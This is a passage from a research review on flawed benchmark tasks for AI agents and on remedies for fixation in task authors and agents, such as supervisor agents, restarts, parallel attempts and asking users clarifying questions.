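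The totals also combine the 12 repaired tasks with 90 that stayed the same. It would be better to run one agent several times on both versions of each repaired task. If it passed one attempt in ten before the repair and nine in ten afterwards, luck would be very unlikely to explain the difference. Rerunning some unchanged tasks would show how much the agent's results normally vary.

Even a large improvement can mislead if the repair makes the task easier. An author might repair the earlier heart-rate task by telling the agent to discard the first ten seconds, leave out the person with the slipping sensor, and take the median. These instructions remove the ambiguity, but if the author wanted to know whether agents would notice a bad sensor, the task no longer tests that. Accepting a wider range of valid answers would preserve more of the original test, if the author can work out which answers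 are valid.

Removing suspect tasks is easier than repairing them but gives less evidence about what was wrong. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* reports that removing the tasks ABA flagged raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. But scores rise whenever someone removes tasks that agents tend to fail, whether those tasks are broken or just hard. An agent that passes 70 out of 100 tasks will score about 78% if ten of the tasks it failed are removed, even if all ten were fair.

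### Working through one failed run

The heart-rate task is a useful case because both the author and the agent could be at fault. The instruction is to report "the average heart rate across participants", and the grader accepts answers from 70.5 to 71.5. Suppose an agent answers 73. Its trajectory shows that it planned from the start to average all 20 people. Later it plotted the recordings, noted long gaps in one of them, and continued with its plan.

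1. **Rule out a broken test.** Check that the machine didn't crash or run out of time, that the reference solution passes, and that an empty answer fails. Here, everything works.

2. **Read the answer against the instruction alone.** Someone who hasn't seen the reference solution should do this if possible. A mean of 20 people's heart rates is an average across participants, so 73 satisfies the task as written.

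3. **List every difference between the agent's work and the reference solution.** The agent kept the first ten seconds, included the person with the slipping sensor, and used the mean. For each difference, ask whether the agent could have known what the author wanted. Ansari and colleagues blame the benchmark for a missing assumption only if the intended answer depends on it and a reader can't infer it unambiguously from the problem. The ten seconds and the median clearly qualify. The sensor is less clear, because the agent could see the gaps but couldn't know how the author had dealt with them.

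4. **Compare other attempts.** *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing tasks, suggests running attempts in batches of five and looking for what the failures have in common. If other runs answer 70, 72 and 74 by sensible methods, the instruction allows too many answers. If they all answer 73, the agents may simply share a habit, so a different model or a human analyst would be more informative. The guide also warns about tasks where agents fail on something other than the intended difficulty. That would be true here if the author meant to test whether agents notice the bad sensor, but most runs failed over the ten seconds.

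5. **Repair what the agent couldn't have known, then run it again.** State the ten-second rule and the median, but don't mention the sensor. Start several runs from the beginning and several from just after the agent decided to include everyone. If the fresh runs notice the sensor and answer 71 while the continued runs still include everyone, the early decision is holding the agent back. If both groups fail, the agent may lack the skill, or leaving that person out may be less obvious than the author thinks.

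The original run is a false failure whatever the last step shows, because 73 was a valid answer to the question the agent received. Carrying on after seeing the gaps may still be premature commitment, but the original task can't measure that, since an agent that handled the sensor properly could still have failed because of the ten seconds or the median.

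## Ways to reduce fixation in task authors and in agents

Benchmark builders have suggested several ways to keep an author's own solution from shaping a task, but no one seems to have tested experimentally whether these reduce fixation in task authors. Researchers have tested more of the remedies for agents, and some helped, while a few made the agents worse.

### Remedies for task authors

Each remedy below interrupts one step in how an author turns a solved problem into a graded task.

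| Remedy | Step it interrupts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else solves the task from the instruction alone | Testing the grader only with the author's program | LatchBio used it to screen tasks, without a comparison group |
| Several people write reference solutions independently | Taking the expected answer from one output | Zanoli and colleagues used it on 30 suspect columns |
| The author lists which behaviours are required and which are incidental | Copying an unstated choice into the grader | Proposed only |
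| The grader uses property tests or differential tests | Comparing the agent's result with the author's | Proposed as a remedy, though programmers already use such tests |

In the earlier heart-rate example, about 34% of competent analysts would match the author on all three unstated choices. One outside solver who hasn't seen the reference solution would therefore differ from the author on at least one choice about 66% of the time, and at least one of two independent solvers would do so about 88% of the time (1 − 0.34² ≈ 0.88). Solvers from the author's lab would be less useful because they may share the author's habits.

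When a task has independent reference solutions, its author builds the grader from all of them. If one analyst gets 71 and another gets 73, the author has to decide whether to accept both answers or change the instruction to rule one out. Writing the extra solutions takes a lot of time. At Chen and colleagues' estimate of 2.5 to 3 hours per program, two extra solutions for each of ScienceAgentBench's 102 tasks would take 510 to 612 hours.

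Gorinova and colleagues suggest that builders who keep a single reference solution list which of its behaviours are required. The heart-rate task, for example, might require a figure in beats per minute but not the use of the median. This list helps most with the curse of knowledge, since writing it prompts authors to state choices they already know about. A fixated author can't list an alternative they have never considered, so someone else, or an automated audit, may need to draft the list from the program.

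They would rather replace tests based on one solution with tests that any correct program can pass. A property test checks a rule that every right answer must satisfy. For example, a sorting function's output must be in increasing order and contain the same numbers as the input. The task author needs both rules, because an empty list is also in order. Such rules are harder to find for data analysis. An average heart rate must lie between the lowest and highest rates, but many wrong answers also fall in that range.

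A differential test runs two or more programs on the same inputs and compares their results. If the task author compares the agent's program with only one other, the test can still reject correct programs. Suppose the task is to sort people by age, and Ana and Ben are both 30. If the author's program puts Ana first, the test will reject programs that put Ben first, although both orders are correct. With several independently written programs to compare against, the grader could ignore details on which the correct ones differ.

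Gorinova and colleagues did not test these suggestions. They also want graders to check broader qualities, such as whether new code reuses existing functions instead of duplicating them. They describe the central open problem as specifying what a system should do without dictating how.

### Rewriting the sex covariate task

The BIXBench question about the disease group labelled ASXL1 illustrates the choices involved in repairing a task. Its reference solution adjusts for sex, which the question doesn't mention.

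Suppose a disease group and a control group have ten people each, and one gene has an expression level of 10 in every woman and 4 in every man, whether or not they have the disease. If the disease group has eight women and the control group has two, the group averages are 8.8 and 5.2. This difference of 3.6 disappears when the analysis adjusts for sex.

Suppose also that 120 genes differ significantly with the adjustment and 150 without it. The author could write the task in several ways.

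| Version | Instruction | Accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Count the genes whose expression differs significantly between the groups. | 120 |
| Adjustment stated | Count these genes, adjusting for sex. | 120 |
| Adjustment optional | Count these genes, and name any covariates you adjust for. | 120 with sex, 150 with none |
| Goal stated | Count the genes that still differ after you account for other recorded differences between the groups. | 120 |

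Telling the agent to adjust for sex is the simplest repair, but the task then no longer tests whether the agent would think to do so. Making the adjustment optional is fair only if both analyses are defensible, and with groups this unbalanced, accepting 150 would reward a mistake. Stating the goal leaves the agent to work out that sex matters, but this works only if no other recorded difference matters, since an agent could reasonably adjust for age too.

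Accepting every defensible answer quickly becomes impractical as the number of choices grows. An analysis with ten choices, each with two options, has 1,024 possible versions. Task authors will usually have to specify most of the choices and leave open only the one or two they want to test.

### When an instruction says too much

A task whose instructions state every choice tests whether an agent can follow orders, not whether it has good judgment. Suppose an agent adjusts for sex in 60% of runs without a reminder and in 95% with one. A benchmark that always includes the reminder would miss this 35-point gap, which may be what a scientist most needs to know before trusting the agent with new data. Running both versions would measure the gap but require twice as many runs.

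Experts also sometimes add unnecessary constraints. For one BIXBench answer, Phylo's reviewers required a decimal format that Tu and colleagues consider arguably unnecessary. This requirement also creates a small new mismatch, because an agent that answers with a percentage now breaks the instruction but may still pass.

### Teaching people about fixation

*Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods* (Howard, Maier and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people copy less from a flawed example after learning about fixation. Twelve teams of four master's students with engineering backgrounds each worked on the three problems from Jansson and Smith's experiments, one per 20-minute session.

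After the first session, the students heard a short lecture on fixation. Before the third session, they learned the "Bad Ideas" method, in which people deliberately think of bad ideas and then try to turn them into good ones. The table gives the number of flawed features per design, calculated from the team-by-team counts.

| Problem | Before the lecture | After the lecture | After Bad Ideas training |
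|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring cup | 1.11 | 0.79 | 1.10 |
| Spill-proof cup | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Bicycle rack | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| All three | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

The teams produced 76 flawed features in 86 designs before the lecture and 48 in 89 designs after it, a statistically significant drop (*p* = 0.025). The rate fell on all three problems. But by the third session, the rates for both cups were back to about their starting levels or higher. The students may have been tired, the Bad Ideas method may have hindered them, or the effect of the lecture may have worn off.

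Twelve teams is a small sample, and all of them heard the lecture, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The students also counted their own flawed features at the end of the day, when they knew what the lecture was supposed to do. A lecture is easy enough for benchmark teams to try, but this experiment is weak evidence that it would help them.

### Giving the agent a supervisor

Liu and colleagues tried to help stuck coding agents by adding a second agent, called the Expert. The coding agent had to explain its understanding of the problem and its proposed repair to the Expert before going ahead. The Expert also reviewed the session periodically and intervened if it saw signs of a flawed strategy. Both agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

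The pair solved 24 (22.2%) of 108 issues that the OpenHands agent had failed alone. OpenHands with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet and no Expert solved only seven. In one of the 24, the working agent planned to pass security settings to a database program as command-line arguments. Before the agent wrote any code, the Expert corrected the plan, explaining that the program reads those settings from environment variables.

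Liu and colleagues don't report rerunning the original agent on the same issues. If it had a 10% chance of solving each one on a second attempt, it would have solved about 11 without any help. Claude 4 Sonnet's low score makes luck a less convincing explanation, but a rerun with the same model would be a better comparison. The Expert's prompt also described types of failure that the team had identified partly from these same issues, so the Expert might do less well on new issues. In six of the rescued runs, the original agent had misread the output of its tests, which isn't clearly fixation.

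Supervision can also harm a capable agent. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier system in which Claude Sonnet 4 gives a coding agent feedback during its run. The feedback raised the success rate of the small model Qwen3.5-9B from 48.2% to 52.4%, but lowered that of the stronger Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6% to 63.4%. Agents may also ignore advice. *Wink* (2026), a study of corrective instructions for coding agents, found that the most common reason agents failed to recover, at 37%, was that they ignored the instructions.

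A supervisor might help most by checking the agent's diagnosis. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that agents repaired the wrong problem in 24% of failed runs, but that this accounted for 39% of all wasted execution. The paper recommends that agents confirm the cause before they continue with a repair and limit how long they spend trying to recover. It did not test either recommendation.

### Telling the agent to look for contrary evidence

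In their experiment with wrong guesses from the user, Xiao and Yu tried a simpler remedy, adding a line that told the agent to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis" before answering. The table gives the resulting changes in percentage points.

| Model | Runs that opened contrary evidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 |
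| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 |

The wrong guess had lowered Sol's accuracy by 42 points, so the instruction recovered nearly all of the loss. Sonnet 4.6 had no detectable loss to recover. GLM-5 improved a lot while opening hardly any more evidence, so it may have made better use of what it opened.

MiniMax M2.5 opened more contrary evidence and became less accurate. It had often given the user's wrong answer even after opening evidence against it, so there was little reason to expect more reading to help, but this doesn't explain why its accuracy fell. Another instruction, to open at least one source for each candidate answer, lowered MiniMax M2.5's accuracy by 12.5 points and helped the other models less than the first instruction did.

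Xiao and Yu describe these tests as exploratory. They also tried the instructions only when the user's guess was wrong. An agent that looks for reasons to doubt a correct guess might end up rejecting it.

### Restarting the agent

A fresh start frees an agent from its earlier ideas but also discards what it has learned. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured this trade-off on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A restart is worthwhile when

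*R* > *V*

where *V* is the chance that the current run will succeed if it continues, and *R* is the chance that a new run will succeed in the steps that remain.

To estimate *V*, they resumed failed runs by Qwen3.6-27B many times from different points. In one run, a search at the sixth step led the agent to the wrong part of the code. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 runs resumed before that step and in none of 32 resumed after it. This looks like premature commitment, but in 30 of the 47 failed runs, the chance of success fell over several steps, with no single step responsible for most of the loss.

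Thirty of the failed runs had a point where restarting looked clearly better than continuing. Fresh runs given the remaining steps succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. But finding these points took an average of 331 resumed runs per failure, far too many for ordinary use. Shen and colleagues estimate that simpler rules would do worse than never restarting. Restarting every run at step 10 would lower success on the affected tasks by 7 percentage points. Restarting where a language model located the first mistake would lower it by 3 to 8 points, partly because the models also flagged "mistakes" in successful runs.

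In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to predict failures from the early part of a run, using 147,002 recorded runs by coding agents. Predictions made 20,000 tokens into a run were no better than chance at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. They then simulated restarts in which the old and new attempts shared one budget. Letting the agent continue gave a higher success rate at a lower cost in 216 of 224 settings. Attempts at the same task mostly had the same outcome, so when one failed, its replacement often failed too.

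Wang and colleagues gave restarted agents a fresh budget and trained a small model to decide when to stop a run. With Qwen3.6-27B, restarting from scratch raised the success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%. Letting the new run inspect and reuse the old run's code edits, but not its reasoning, raised the rate to 71.8%. They withheld the reasoning because they had noticed that written summaries led new runs to repeat the old mistakes.

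The figures also suggest why the edits helped. The monitor stopped about 39 of every 100 runs, of which 23 would have failed and 16 would have succeeded. Restarting from nothing rescued 4.6 of the failures but lost 4.4 of the successes. Restarting with the old edits available rescued 6.6 and lost 1.4. So about three of the five points gained over a plain restart came from losing fewer successes, and two from rescuing more failures. The method used 43.8% more tokens than a single attempt, and the test covered only 100 tasks.

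### Running several attempts

Running several attempts in parallel helps less if they all begin the same way. In *Beyond Parallel Sampling*, Murali, Coelho and colleagues (2026) found that search agents often started separate attempts with nearly identical queries. On a question about a NASA award, all four attempts began with the same search and found the same wrong award number.

As a remedy, they had the model propose 16 opening queries, selected a set that differed as much as possible, and started four attempts from that set. Across five open models, the chance that at least one attempt was right rose by an average of 2.8 to 7.4 percentage points on questions that require several facts. A user would still have to pick the right answer from the four. The largest model had only 12 billion parameters, and the team did not test coding agents. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) points out another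 limit of independent attempts, that a failure in one cannot inform the others.

Dividing the work among several agents might also keep an agent from getting stuck. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol trying to rebuild a program called delta. After six hours, its version matched all 34 examples supplied with the task. It then invented its own test cases and spent most of its later effort on them. Between 10.5 and 20 hours, the number of hidden tests it passed rose only from 706 to 714 out of 949.

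In a separate run, a main agent divided the work by feature among several other agents. In 4.3 hours, these agents passed 143 of the 235 tests that the single agent still failed at the end of its run. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often dividing the work helps.

Safdar and Saadeldin propose similar remedies for research agents. An agent could develop several competing designs in parallel, or try a completely new mechanism at regular intervals even if it seems unlikely to work. They present these as hypotheses and have not tested them.

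### Asking the user

An agent that can ask about a vague instruction doesn't have to guess what it means, but many agents rarely ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each ran 100 sessions of office tasks with missing information and had a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through, and Sonnet's 50%. By then, an agent may have done a lot of work based on a wrong guess.

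*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* scores agents on both the relevance of their questions and how many of the gaps in a task they ask about:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of questions that address a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent asks about. Suppose a task has five gaps. If an agent asks ten questions and four of them each address a different gap, its precision is 0.4 and its recall is 0.8, so it scores 0.53. If it asks only one question, about a real gap, it scores 0.33. The benchmark's developers trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward based on this score. The model asked better questions and passed more tasks, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of task.

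Task authors could use agents' questions too. If several agents ask whether to adjust for sex, the author has probably left out something that matters. The author can then add it to the instruction, or leave it out on purpose and let agents ask.
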